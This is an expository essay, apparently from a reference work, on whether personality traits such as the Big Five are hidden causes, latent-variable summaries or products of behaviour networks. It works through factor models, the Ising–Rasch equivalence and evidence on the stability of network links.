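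Both philosophers emphasised experiments in which something trivial changes what people do. In one, theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Some kind of help was offered by 63 percent of those with time to spare, but by only 10 percent of those in the greatest hurry. This is one of the effects that Funder and Ozer recalculated as correlations, and it comes to −.39. The result is disturbing, but the researchers saw each student pass the man only once, so it cannot show whether the students who stopped would also have been more helpful elsewhere. Hurry could make every student less helpful without changing which students are more helpful than others. Hartshorne and May's repeated tests of the same children are better evidence for the philosophers' conclusion.

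One way to defend traits is to claim less for them. *Vice Explanations for Conspiracism, Fundamentalism, and Extremism* argues that the experiments show at most that robust virtues and vices are rarer than people think, and that common sense does not specify how widely a trait must extend. A conspiracy theorist may be narrow-minded about one conspiracy theory after another but open-minded about sport. This defence is closer to the view of Doris, who also accepts traits limited to a domain, and the remaining disagreement is partly about how wide the domains are.

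*Virtues, vices, and situations* (2016) argues against replacing ordinary traits with narrow ones. It holds that ordinary trait ascription is a matter of degree, so someone can be fairly honest without being honest everywhere. It also argues that ordinary trait words serve purposes in moral life that narrow traits cannot. For example, parents choosing a guardian for their children want to know whether the person is honest, and learning that he is honest in exams would not reassure them much.

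Another defence of traits relies on averages. If people's average behaviour over weeks is as stable as Fleeson found, broad traits exist, at least as tendencies. Doris objected to this use of aggregation, and for some virtues the objection is serious. A sociable person can have many quiet evenings, but a husband who is faithful on 360 days of the year is not a faithful husband. To call someone faithful or trustworthy, we need to know how they behave when temptation is strong, and weeks of ordinary life may include no such occasion.

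## Does the statistical evidence show that traits are hidden causes?

Alice's average level of outgoingness may stay the same for years, but that does not show what keeps it stable. Psychologists who believe in a hidden cause rely mainly on correlations between people's answers to different questionnaire items. Factor analysis can summarise these correlations without any claim about what produces them, whereas a latent-variable model treats each dimension as an unobserved cause of the answers. The British psychologist Charles Spearman began this line of work in 1904 with his studies of intelligence.

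### How the model works

Suppose four items ask how much people like parties, how readily they talk to strangers, how many friends they have and how often they speak up in groups. To keep the arithmetic simple, rescale the answers to each item so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. The model for the answer that person *i* gives to item *j* is then

*x*ᵢⱼ = λⱼθᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here θ (theta) is the person's level of the trait, λ (lambda) is the item's loading, and *e* is error, which covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a bad mood or a misread word. If Alice is 1.5 standard deviations above average in extraversion and the party item has a loading of .8, the model predicts an answer 1.2 standard deviations above average. Her actual answer will usually be higher or lower.

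The model also assumes that the errors on different items are unrelated, so the trait is the only reason why answers correlate. Among people with the same level of extraversion, those who like parties most should be no more likely than the rest to talk to strangers. Psychologists call this local independence. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but the correlation largely disappears among children of the same age. Researchers can look up a child's age, but they have to infer extraversion from the answers.

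Suppose the loadings of the four items are .8, .7, .6 and .5. The model then predicts that two items will correlate at the product of their loadings:

| | Parties (.8) | Strangers (.7) | Friends (.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers (.7) | .56 | | |
| Friends (.6) | .48 | .42 | |
| Speaking up (.5) | .40 | .35 | .30 |

A researcher sees only the six correlations, but they contain a clue that a single trait produced them. There are three ways to divide four items into two pairs. For each division, multiply the correlations within the two pairs. With *r*₁₂ for the correlation between the first and second items, and so on, this gives

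- *r*₁₂ × *r*₃₄ = .56 × .30 = .168
- *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ = .48 × .35 = .168
- *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃ = .40 × .42 = .168

The three products are equal because each multiplies all four loadings together. The model therefore predicts this equality whatever the loadings are. If the correlation between having friends and speaking up were .50 instead of .30, the first product would be .28 and the other two would still be .168. No single trait with unrelated errors could produce that pattern. A researcher might then suspect that those two items share something besides extraversion.

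Three items can't provide this test, because the researcher can always find three loadings that reproduce three positive correlations. For the first three items above, the loading of the party item is the square root of .56 × .48 / .42, which is .8. With other correlations, the same formula occasionally gives an impossible loading above 1. Four items have six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail. In practice the products never agree exactly, and researchers have to judge whether the mismatch is small enough to attribute to chance or to ignore.

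### Does the trait produce the answers, or the answers the score?

The equation above belongs to a reflective model, in which the trait causes the answers. For example, psychologists assume that dominant people are more inclined to agree with items such as "I would make a good military leader" because they are dominant.

In a formative model the arrows run the other way, from the items to the score. The standard example is socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. A raise increases someone's status, but no earlier rise in a hidden quantity called status caused the raise. Income and education need not correlate. Removing income from the list would change what "status" means, whereas a reflective measure of dominance can lose an item and still measure the same trait, only less precisely.

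Buss and Craik's count of dominant acts is formative in this sense, since the acts make up the score. The disagreement between the descriptive view and latent-variable realism therefore becomes a choice between formative and reflective models. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, point out that psychologists have no prior reason to prefer either model, yet nearly always use the reflective one. The choice affects later research. According to *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014), if mental abilities correlate because they help one another to develop, then general intelligence is a formative index with no causal role, and looking for its genes or its place in the brain is useless.

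### The argument that the model requires realism

Borsboom and his co-authors argued that anyone who uses a reflective model already assumes that the latent variable is more than a convenient total of the answers. If it were only a total, every new set of items would define a new variable. Two people who took different versions of a test could not be compared on the same trait, and computerised tests that choose each question based on earlier answers would make no sense. But psychologists do use such tests, and believe that they measure one thing with different questions.

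Borsboom and colleagues' best-known argument is that you can be wrong about something only if there is a fact of the matter. They quote the psychologist Samuel Messick: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist." Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, and the psychologist concludes that John is more intelligent. The psychologist could be mistaken, and the model gives the probability of such a mistake. But there can be a mistake only if John and Jane have true positions on the trait that the scores misrepresent.

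They apply the same reasoning to the common remark that all statistical models are false. A model that wrongly assumes a bell curve is false because the real distribution has another shape, so the remark presupposes a reality that the model misdescribes.

The argument from error does not establish a hidden cause. A psychologist who counts Alice's conversations for a week may be wrong about her average over the year, but that average only describes what she does. The causal claim comes from choosing a reflective model, in which the trait produces the answers. The argument concerns what users of that model are committed to, so it leaves open whether they are right. Borsboom and colleagues state that a model can fit the data even if the latent variable does not exist.

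### Different models, same correlations

Very different models can predict the same correlations, which is one reason for caution. Suppose extraversion has no degrees, and half of the population are party people and the other half are homebodies. Party people score .8 of a standard deviation above the general average on the party item, .7 above it on the strangers item, .6 on the friends item and .5 on the speaking-up item. Homebodies score the same distances below. Within each group, the answers are unrelated. This population has exactly the six correlations in the table above, so it passes the test of the three products, although everyone within a type is equally extraverted.

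More generally, a model with a certain number of types predicts the same averages, variances and correlations as a model with one fewer continuous dimension. This is because two points fix a line, three points fix a plane, and six points can span five dimensions. As Borsboom and colleagues note, factor analysis therefore can't distinguish the Big Five factors from a "Big Six" set of personality types. The correlations behind the Big Five don't show whether people differ in degree or in kind, though other features of the data, such as the shape of the distribution of scores, might.

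Their other example, from a 1978 paper by Wood, concerns the Rasch model, a latent-variable model for test questions that people get right or wrong. In this model, the chance of a right answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Wood showed that if people toss a set of coins and a researcher records each toss as an answer to a test question, the results fit the Rasch model perfectly. The researcher could then give everyone a score for an ability that does not exist.

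The coins are less worrying for personality research than the six types. Coin tosses are independent of one another, so they look like the answers of people who all have the same ability. A check would find no correlations for an ability to explain. Answers to personality items do correlate, often strongly, and something must account for that. The coins still show that good fit alone is weak evidence, because a model can fit simply because the data contain no correlations to explain.

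### Using the model without believing in the trait

Some philosophers conclude that researchers can use reflective models without being realists. Hood (2013) thought that Borsboom and colleagues had wrongly assumed that testing a hypothesis about a hidden trait requires believing that the trait exists. A detective, after all, can investigate a suspect without believing him guilty. But Hood thought the test was pointless unless evidence could, in principle, justify belief in the trait.

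In *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, the philosopher Clayton Peterson argues that researchers can accept a model, and use it to explain and predict people's answers, without believing that it is true. They need only believe that it can be empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with what they observe. Peterson takes this idea from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who proposed it for science in general.

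Peterson's main argument is that two incompatible models can both fit. He took 1,200 people's answers to twelve items about whether work met their needs for autonomy, competence and good relationships. One common rule for choosing items led to a model with four items for each need, and another rule led to a model with two. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit and .9 is acceptable, the larger model scored .946 and the smaller one .998. Peterson argues that if good fit justified believing a model is true, researchers would be justified in believing two models that contradict each other.

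This example is not very convincing, because the two models need not conflict. If four items all reflect a need for competence, then so do any two of them. The choice between five dimensions and six types supports Peterson's point better, since people cannot differ only in degree and also only in kind. A realist can still reply that good fit was never enough to justify belief in a trait, which must rest on several kinds of evidence together.

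Borsboom and colleagues had also raised a difficulty for the empiricist, who calls a model "true" only in the sense that it fits the data. Sometimes a model with one latent variable and a model with two correlated ones fit equally well. Assuming that the second model is true is then the same as assuming that the first is, so a researcher could estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one. They thought it would take ingenuity to make sense of this, but admitted that it need not trouble someone who never took the variables to be real. Peterson's approach suits a psychologist who wants to predict accurately which job applicants will enjoy sales work, but it is less helpful to one who wants to know whether Alice and Beth, who go to equally many parties, have anything inside them in common.

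### From differences among people to causes in one person

Borsboom and colleagues accept that a latent-variable model can support the claim that differences in extraversion between people cause differences in their answers. They deny that it shows that a person's extraversion causes that person's own answers.

Suppose that, in the model, people at John's level of intelligence have a 70 percent chance of getting a simple sum right. This could mean that each of them would get it right 70 percent of the time, or that 70 percent of them would always get it right and the other 30 percent never would. Both possibilities produce the same results when everyone answers once, so we can't tell from the data whether the 70 percent chance applies to John himself or only to the group.

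They also follow Einstein as he continues the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 on an intelligence test. He reads the item, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, perhaps remembers Fibonacci, and writes 13. The steps in this account involve perception, memory and insight, but none of them is general intelligence. One could describe Alice's answer to the party item in the same way. She reads it, remembers enjoying herself last Saturday and circles 5. A realist will reply that she enjoyed Saturday because of her extraversion. That may well be true, but correlations among thousands of other people's answers do not test this claim about how Alice works.

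A short man in platform shoes can reach a high shelf, just as a tall man can, so adding height to one person has the same effect as replacing him with a taller one. Borsboom and colleagues thought that nobody had shown this for intelligence or the Big Five. Two people may even get the same score in different ways, since one may fail a puzzle because he forgets the pattern and another because he cannot picture the rotation.

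In 2015 the philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected to this view of causes. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) reports his argument, which rests on Judea Pearl's account of causation, in which X causes Y if setting X to a different value would change Y. Weinberger argued that anything that is a cause in a population must be a cause in some part of it, and so in at least one person. For instance, smoking could not cause lung cancer in a population if it made no difference to any smoker.

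Borsboom replied that a score on a latent variable, unlike smoking, only gives a person's place relative to others. To say that John is one standard deviation above average in general intelligence means only that about 84 percent of people are below him. His score could therefore fall to 0 because he became less intelligent, or because he stayed the same and the population's average rose by one standard deviation. His test score, if it too is relative to the population, would fall either way. Borsboom compares this to the 2014 Tour de France, where Vincenzo Nibali received the yellow jersey because he finished first. He could have missed out on it by riding more slowly or because someone else rode faster.

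The reply is ingenious, but few believers in traits would want the kind of cause it defends. On this reading, Alice would become less extraverted if many very sociable people moved to her town. Borsboom wrote that he did not find the reading desirable, plausible or sensible, and that searches for the genes of intelligence or the neural basis of personality hardly make sense if they concern only differences among people. He wanted to show that no one is logically required to accept causes within the person. Weinberger still seems right that when most psychologists say extraversion makes people go to parties, they mean that it makes a difference in Alice. They need evidence about individuals to support that claim.

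### Do individuals have the Big Five?

Researchers can get such evidence by questioning one person many times and analysing that person's answers alone. Factor analysis then shows which of the person's feelings and acts rise and fall together over time. If Alice's feelings and acts varied from day to day along the same five dimensions on which people differ, that would support the realist's view, because changes in Alice would resemble differences between her and other people.

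*The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom and colleagues, 2009) describes simulations in which a model fitted the differences among people without describing each person accurately. Peter Molenaar and his co-workers created artificial people whose answers varied over time. The number of factors behind the answers differed from person to person, from one to four. When the researchers analysed the differences among these people in the usual way, a one-factor model fitted well. In another simulation, they scored each artificial person twice, once with the group's model and once with a model of that person's own answers over time. The two sets of scores correlated weakly and sometimes negatively.

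This can happen because correlations among people depend partly on differences in their averages, and those differences may follow a pattern that no individual's ups and downs follow. For example, keen party-goers can have more energy than other people even though Alice has less in the weeks when she goes to more parties. The reverse inference is also unsafe, since people who all vary over time along a single dimension may differ from one another along several.

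It would be absurd for a stable characteristic to vary within each person exactly as it varies among people. If IQ did, and 20 percent of people scored above 115, each person would score above 115 on 20 percent of occasions. But the same dimensions could still appear within people and among them while each person keeps a different average. Only repeated measurements of the same people can show whether they do.

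Studies suggest that correlations found among people often differ from those within individuals. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Borkenau and Ostendorf that found substantial discrepancies between the five-factor structure among people and the structure within individuals. *Person, Population, Mechanism* cites Molenaar and Campbell's analysis of individuals' repeated answers to a Big Five questionnaire as further evidence. It also describes a comparison by Fisher and colleagues, who used six samples and found that fear and avoidance always correlated positively among people. The correlations within individuals were much more mixed, and a few people were apparently more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

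Studies of mental disorder have found similar differences. In *Examining the Dynamic Structure of Daily Internalizing and Externalizing Behavior*, Wright and colleagues studied the daily lives of people with personality disorders. According to the editorial *Dynamic Personality Science*, differences among the patients fell into two familiar dimensions, one for inward troubles such as anxiety and one for outward troubles such as aggression. Describing changes within patients took four dimensions: negative feelings, detachment, hostility and impulsivity. A therapist whose patient is hostile one week and detached the next would learn little about these changes from the patient's position on the first two dimensions.

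These findings do not refute a hidden cause that stays constant. An adult's height hardly changes, so repeated measurements of one adult would differ mostly because of measurement error, yet height explains why some people can reach the top shelf. Extraversion might be similar. But if it were perfectly constant, Alice's answers to different items would vary from day to day only by error and would hardly correlate with each other over time. Borsboom and colleagues thought that Borkenau and Ostendorf's data contradicted this prediction for the Big Five. Something that changes seems to link a person's answers, and it need not be what distinguishes one person from another.

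*The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* imagines two teams of visitors from another planet studying cars. One team takes a few cars apart and finds fuel systems, cooling systems and transmissions. The other observes thousands of cars on the road and concludes that they differ in sportiness, reliability and luxury. The two reports are compatible, and a sporty car will probably have more cylinders than a family car, but sportiness is not one of its parts. If the Big Five are like sportiness, they describe real differences that have causes in each person, but they are not those causes.

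### Schimmack's defence of traits as causes

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack defends the realist position in *Attack on the Pseudometricians*, a 2024 post on his blog, Replication Index. He accuses Borsboom and his colleagues of spreading a needless fear of latent variables. He objects in particular to their claim that something constant in a person cannot be a cause because it does not vary. He replies that gravity is constant and still stops him from jumping ten feet into the air, and that the Arctic stays covered in ice because the temperature stays below zero.

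This is a good objection to the claim about constants. We can say that Alice's steady extraversion causes her steady sociability if a change in her extraversion would have changed her sociability. But Schimmack's examples are persuasive because we know from other evidence how gravity and temperature work. They do not help to show that there is a single thing in Alice whose removal would make her less fond of parties, less talkative and less friendly all at once.

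Schimmack also argues that latent variables are unavoidable because all measurement contains error. When researchers ask both members of a couple how often they had sex in the past month, the two reports typically correlate at about .6. The true number is the same for both partners, so the reports would agree perfectly if they contained no error. Neither report causes the other. They correlate because both reflect the true number, which researchers do not observe. He uses this argument to answer the psychologist William Revelle, who had compared latent variables to the Easter Bunny. If being unobserved meant that latent variables did not exist, measurement error would not exist either.

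The example shows that an unobserved quantity can be real. But this quantity is a number of acts, which someone who thinks traits only summarise conduct can accept. Both partners are also reporting on the same quantity, whereas a liking for parties and a readiness to talk to strangers are different things. Their correlation does not show that both are imperfect measures of a third thing. Schimmack recognises this gap, writing that only research into personality itself, not psychometrics (the science of psychological measurement), can establish whether the Big Five exist. He finds some support for internal causes in twin studies, which add evidence from outside the questionnaire.

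In *Personometrics*, a 2025 post on the same blog, Schimmack argues that questionnaire answers and real behaviour have a common cause. Circling 5 on an item about shyness does not make anyone shy at a reception. If people who circle high numbers also hang back when researchers watch them meet strangers, something must produce both, and he takes this to be the trait. He proposes testing personality measures against behaviour as well as against other answers. He also calls the Big Five model an untested theory and criticises personality psychologists for not testing it properly.

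A correlation between answers and conduct rules out the possibility that the questionnaire measures only a habit of circling high numbers. But the answers may depend on the conduct. Bob may circle 5 on a shyness question because he remembers hanging back at the last three receptions. He may hang back at the next one because he knows nobody there, and he may know nobody there because he hung back at the earlier ones. His answers and his conduct would then both show shyness without a separate trait causing them.

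## Could behaviours that influence one another produce traits without a hidden cause?

Bob's shyness may be only a loop in which he hangs back at one reception, knows nobody at the next, and so hangs back again. Cramer and colleagues built a general theory of personality from loops like this. They argued that liking people is a reason to go to parties, and that someone who doesn't like people can hardly like parties. On their view, "I like people" and "I like to go to parties" are therefore not two measurements of a single trait, extraversion.

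Christensen, in *Personality Structure After the Big Five*, defines the components of such a network as "every feeling, thought, or act" that has a "unique causal system", meaning that something affects it that does not affect the other components in the same way. Liking parties and finishing work on time are separate components because either can change while the other stays the same.

Cramer and colleagues allowed for several kinds of link between components. Some are directly causal, as when talking to strangers leads to friendships. Some are homeostatic, meaning they restore a balance. For example, Alice is tired after three late nights and stays at home. Others are logical, such as the link between liking parties and liking people.

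The network extends beyond the person, because people choose their surroundings, which then affect them. Alice takes a job at a hotel reception because she enjoys meeting people, and the job brings her more acquaintances and more practice at small talk. Over time, habits and circumstances come to fit each other, and the network settles into an equilibrium, a state it returns to after a small disturbance. This could explain why Alice stays equally outgoing, on average, for years, since her habits, friends and job sustain one another.

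A simple rule shows how an equilibrium works. Suppose there are four habits (going to parties, talking to strangers, seeing friends and speaking up in groups), and a person gains or keeps each one exactly when they have at least two of the other three. Someone with all four will keep them, and someone with none will not gain any. If Bob has none and forces himself to speak up in groups, that habit has no support and soon lapses. If he takes up three habits together, he keeps them and gains the fourth. Two people who follow the same rule can therefore differ permanently because they started with different habits.

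### Four behaviours without a common cause

Most habits are matters of degree, so it is more realistic to give each one a level. Suppose each of the four behaviours raises each of the others with a weight of .2. The level of party-going is then

*x*₁ = .2(*x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄) + *e*₁

and the other three behaviours have equations of the same form. Here *e*₁ is noise, meaning everything else that affects party-going, such as living near a dance hall. Each behaviour has its own noise, equal in size to the others' and unrelated to them, so the behaviours have no common cause.

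Solving the four equations together gives

*x*₁ = 1.25*e*₁ + .417(*e*₂ + *e*₃ + *e*₄)

Party-going now depends on the noise in all four behaviours, because a change in any one of them spreads to the rest. If each noise term has a variance of 1, the variance of party-going is 1.25² + 3 × .417², or about 2.08. Its covariance with another behaviour, which measures how far the two vary together, is 2 × 1.25 × .417 + 2 × .417², or about 1.39. The correlation is 1.39 / 2.08, or 2/3.

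By symmetry, every pair of behaviours correlates at 2/3. A model with one hidden trait and four loadings of about .82 predicts exactly the same correlations, since .82 × .82 is about .67. The correlations also pass the test of the three products, which all equal .44. A psychologist who saw only these correlations would find one strong dimension and might well name it extraversion.

Small changes in the weights have large effects:

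| Weight of each influence | Correlation between any two behaviours | Rise in each of the others when one behaviour is held up by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| .1 | .27 | .13 |
| .2 | .67 | .33 |
| .3 | .98 | .75 |

At a weight of 1/3, the feedback never dies down and the network has no equilibrium. The perfect fit of a single factor also depends on the weights being equal. If they are unequal, it will usually fit only approximately, though this might not be detectable in a small sample.

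### Holding one behaviour up

The two explanations imply different results when someone intervenes. Suppose Alice's friends raise her party-going by one unit and keep it there. If a hidden trait produces all four behaviours, the other three will not change, just as pushing up the needle of a thermometer does not warm the room. In the network, the other three each rise by .2 at first. They also raise one another, so the increase grows to .28, then .312, and settles at 1/3. At that level, each of the three gets .2 from party-going and .2 × 2/3, or about .133, from the other two.

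Observation alone would not reveal this difference. On either model, someone who happens to be one unit above average in party-going will, on average, be two-thirds of a unit above average in each of the other behaviours.

In practice it is hard to change one behaviour and nothing else. A coach who gets Bob to go to parties may also make him more confident, which could affect his other habits even if they have a common cause. Trials of therapy and coaching come closest to the test, but they usually target several habits at once.

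A realist can also accept that conduct affects the trait. Perhaps a year of parties would make Bob more extraverted, which would then increase the other three behaviours. A network model can also predict these increases, but in a different pattern. If the effect passes through the trait, it should change each behaviour in proportion to that behaviour's loading on the trait. In a network, the effect spreads along particular links, so Bob might make friends before he begins to speak up in groups, and a behaviour with no path from party-going would not change.

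### A precedent in research on intelligence

Psychologists had already used this kind of explanation for intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern researchers call the positive manifold. Many explain it by a general factor, *g*, which they associate with a single capacity or process in the mind or brain. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed that the pattern could arise purely because mental abilities help one another to develop, which they called mutualism. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches the child more words.

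Their model uses equations from ecology, where species that benefit one another can reach larger populations. The growth of ability *i* follows

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ Σⱼ*M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the current level of the ability and *a*ᵢ is its rate of growth. *K*ᵢ is the level it would reach without help, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the amount of help it gets from ability *j*. Growth stops when

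*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ*M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

This has the same form as the equation for party-going, with *K* in place of the noise. If the *K* values are unrelated and each *M* is .2, four abilities will correlate at 2/3, although no general ability produced the correlations.

This explanation is easier to test for intelligence than for personality. Children's abilities grow over many years, so researchers can test whether a larger vocabulary at eight leads to faster progress in reasoning by nine. By the time adults fill in a personality questionnaire, their habits may have long since settled and stopped influencing one another.

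### When the two models make the same predictions

Researchers usually estimate a network from questionnaire answers. They draw a link between two items if the answers remain associated after controlling for all the other items. One measure of such a link is the partial correlation, which is 2/7, or about .29, for every pair in the four-behaviour example.

In a population where one hidden trait with loadings of .82 produces the four behaviours and none of them affects another, the correlations are again 2/3, so the partial correlations are again .29. A researcher would draw the same six links. The links would correctly describe the associations, but anyone who read them as influences would be wrong.

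The same problem arises for yes-or-no answers. The standard network model for these is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each particle in a magnet points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, much as a "yes" to one item may make a "yes" to another more likely. *Network Psychometrics* (2016), a chapter on these methods, explains how the Ising model is equivalent to a family of latent-variable models for yes-or-no questions.

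A simple case shows how the equivalence works. Score "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, and link all four items with equal strength ω. If each item on its own is equally likely to get either answer, the probability of a pattern of answers is proportional to

exp(ω × the sum, over all six pairs, of the product of the two answers)

If all four answers agree, each of the six products is 1 and the sum is 6. If one answer differs, the sum is 0. If the answers split two and two, the sum is −2. With ω = .25, all four answers agree about 44 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for unrelated answers.

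The sum over pairs also equals (*s*² − 4)/2, where *s* is the total of the four answers, so the probability of a pattern is proportional to exp(ω*s*²/2). By a standard identity, this is the average of exp(√ω*s*θ) over values of θ that follow a bell curve. Since *s* is a sum of four answers, exp(√ω*s*θ) is a product of four terms, one for each answer. For any fixed θ, the answers are therefore independent of one another, and the odds of a "yes" increase with θ.

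This is the Rasch model, with θ as the hidden trait. It has no links between items, but it gives every pattern of answers the same probability as the network, which links all its items to one another and has no trait. The match is exact only if θ has a particular distribution in the population, which depends on the strength of the links. In that case, a researcher who saw only the answers could not tell which model had produced them.

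Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, added a common effect as another possible source of the same associations, alongside a common cause and components that affect one another. A common effect can create associations when researchers select people based on something the items jointly influence. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) uses the same three-way division and notes that by 2002 another researcher had independently proposed extending latent-variable models into networks, because answers often remain correlated when the latent variable is held constant.

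Because of this equivalence, a hidden-cause model's good fit to questionnaire data is not evidence against a network, or vice versa. The equivalence also weakens Borsboom and colleagues' argument that using a reflective model commits a researcher to a real trait, since the same formula describes a network that contains no trait.

### Five hundred students and the five-factor model

Some latent-variable models fail, however. Cramer and colleagues tested a five-factor model on 500 students' answers to a 240-item Big Five questionnaire. In this model each item depends on only one factor, the factors may correlate, and nothing else links the items.

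The 240 items have 28,680 correlations, one for each pair. The model has to reproduce them with 240 loadings and 10 correlations between factors, which leaves 28,430 degrees of freedom, or ways in which it could fail. If the model were exactly true, chi-square, a measure of misfit, should be close to that number. It was 60,839, which is far too high to be due to chance.

Cramer and colleagues also drew the items as a network. Items from the same dimension tended to cluster, but many also had links to items from other dimensions, so the five groups were not sharply separated. The network theory predicts this. If feeling comfortable with people affects both how much Alice talks and how kind she is, for example, it connects extraversion with agreeableness.

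The misfit is real, but the chi-square may exaggerate it. Chi-square tests whether a model is exactly right, and with so many items and only 500 people it tends to be too high even for a correct model. Another common index, the RMSEA, estimates the misfit per degree of freedom. Here it is about .048, and many researchers regard values below .05 as a close fit. But the RMSEA can also mislead, because it averages a few hundred badly wrong predictions with tens of thousands that are easy to get right.

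Christensen thinks the problem is general. He writes that the Big Five rarely fit adequately in this type of test, even with carefully chosen items, because some answers stay correlated after the model accounts for the five factors. Some researchers have suggested looser standards of fit, which he compares to raising the threshold for statistical significance. He prefers network models, which do not assume local independence.

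A trait theorist can reply that the test rejects only one strict version of the five-factor model. In other versions that use hidden causes, an item might depend on two factors, or narrower traits might lie beneath the broad ones. The network's better fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that may use all 28,680 links can reproduce any set of correlations.

Other studies using network methods have found different numbers of dimensions. Christensen describes one by Castro, Ferreira and Ferreira (2020), who analysed 345,780 people's answers to a 120-item questionnaire. Their method, which allowed an item to belong to several groups, grouped the items into 35 dimensions and then grouped those into 9. This gives some reason to doubt that five is the right number, but it does not show that the items influence one another, because nine hidden causes with overlapping effects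 could produce a similar pattern.

### Two behaviours or one behaviour asked about twice

Suppose a questionnaire includes both "I like parties" and "I enjoy going to parties". The answers will correlate very highly because the two items measure the same thing, not because liking parties causes people to enjoy going to them. An estimated network will still show a thick line between the two items.

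Questionnaires contain many near-duplicate items, because a traditional test becomes more reliable when its items resemble one another. In a network, these items create links that look like influences but reflect only similar wording. They can also make a component look more important than it is. If three items ask about parties, each is strongly linked to the other two, and a researcher might conclude that party-going is central to extraversion.

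Christensen and his co-authors therefore combine overlapping items before they estimate a network, using a method called Unique Variable Analysis. They define a component as "an item or set of items that share a unique common cause". This is sensible, but it brings back a hidden cause on a smaller scale. Several answers about parties correlate because they all reflect one liking for parties, which is how latent-variable realists think about extraversion. The two sides then disagree about how broad such causes are.

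Logical links raise a related problem, because the intervention test does not apply to them. If liking people is part of what it means to like parties, nobody could raise one while holding the other fixed. Cramer and colleagues subtitled their paper "you can't like parties if you don't like people". This is hard to test as a logical claim, and also doubtful, since some people go to parties for the dancing. It can be tested as a causal claim by checking whether people who come to like others more go on to enjoy parties more.

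### Needs and goals

In *Passing to the functionalists instead of passing them by*, Denissen, Wood and Penke (2012) welcomed the attempt to explain personality without treating factors such as the Big Five as causes. They objected that the network treated all its components alike and distinguished them only by numbers, such as how many links each had. They argued that a realistic model must also include components that organise the others, such as needs and comparators. A comparator, like a thermostat, compares the present situation with a desired one and prompts action if they differ.

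Suppose Alice needs a certain amount of company. After a quiet week she goes to a party, and if there is no party she phones three friends. The two behaviours substitute for each other, so keeping her party-going high would reduce her phone calls, whereas the simple network with positive weights predicts an increase. Across a large group of people, party-going and phone calls could still correlate positively, because people who need more company do more of both.

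Needs could also explain why the links differ between people. Beth, who dreads evenings alone, might stay at home if she had a lodger, while a lodger who enjoys parties might lead Alice to go out more. A network that records only how often each woman goes out, phones friends and talks to strangers omits the needs that would predict this difference.

Supporters of the network theory can add the need for company to the network. Cramer and colleagues already include feelings and thoughts as well as acts, and wanting company is a feeling. But a need that affects party-going, phone calls and small talk is a common cause of all three. Unlike extraversion as realists usually understand it, this need is narrow and rises and falls with circumstances. A network that includes needs therefore mixes the two models, with local common causes and feedback between them.

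### Where the lasting differences come from

The noise terms in the four-behaviour example raise another objection. If *e*₁ were a passing influence, such as a free evening, its effect would fade and Alice would soon be no more extraverted than anyone else. At least some of these influences have to last to produce stable differences between people. Mutualism likewise assumes that each child has a lasting *K* for every ability.

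A trait theorist can therefore say that the network replaces one broad disposition with four narrow ones, since something about Alice must favour party-going and something else must favour talking to strangers. This is a fair point, but these lasting influences need not be inside her. She might live near a dance hall, for example, or have a sister who gives parties. The narrow dispositions are also unrelated in the example, so together they do not amount to extraversion.

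Under the rule about four habits, however, two people with no lasting differences of that kind can settle into different states because of their histories. That version of the theory predicts that a large enough push, such as three new habits at once, should move someone to the other state for good, without further effort. If people usually drifted back after such a push, it would suggest that something else was keeping them near their old level.

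### How well do the links hold up?

To explain anyone's personality with the network theory, researchers need to know which links exist. In *new paper on stability and accuracy of psychological networks*, Fried warned that the field might be heading for a replication crisis because its methods are so data-driven. He imagined a network of eight components with equally strong links, in which no component is more central than any other. In a sample from that population, the estimated links will differ by chance. A researcher could then pick out a "most central" component, and another sample would probably give a different one.

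The precision of the estimated links depends heavily on sample size. With answers from 500 people, an estimate of .29 for one of the links in the four-behaviour network has a margin of error of about .08 either way, compared with about .18 for 100 people. Cramer and colleagues' network of 240 items had 28,680 possible links, or 57 for every student in their sample.

In *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (2026), Huth, Haslbeck and colleagues reanalysed 293 published networks from 126 papers in psychology and the social sciences to check how much evidence there was for or against each possible link. For each one they calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data are if the link exists than if it does not. Starting from even odds, a Bayes factor of 3 gives a 75 percent probability that the link exists, and a factor of 10 gives 91 percent. Factors below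 1 are evidence against the link, so a factor of 1/3 gives a 75 percent probability that it does not exist.

The evidence was inconclusive for one-third of the links, with a Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3. About half had weak evidence for or against them. Fewer than 20 percent had strong evidence, meaning a Bayes factor above 10 or below 1/10. Larger samples gave more robust results.

Huth and colleagues concluded that readers should be cautious about individual links, not that the published networks were wrong. Their finding does little to weaken the general idea that components influence one another, but it does more to weaken specific claims, such as that Alice's friendships depend on her small talk and not on her parties. The tutorial *Bayesian Analysis of Cross-Sectional Networks* recommends methods of this kind because the usual ones do not properly measure uncertainty. A missing line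 in a network drawing may mean that there is good evidence against a link, or only that there are too few data to detect one.

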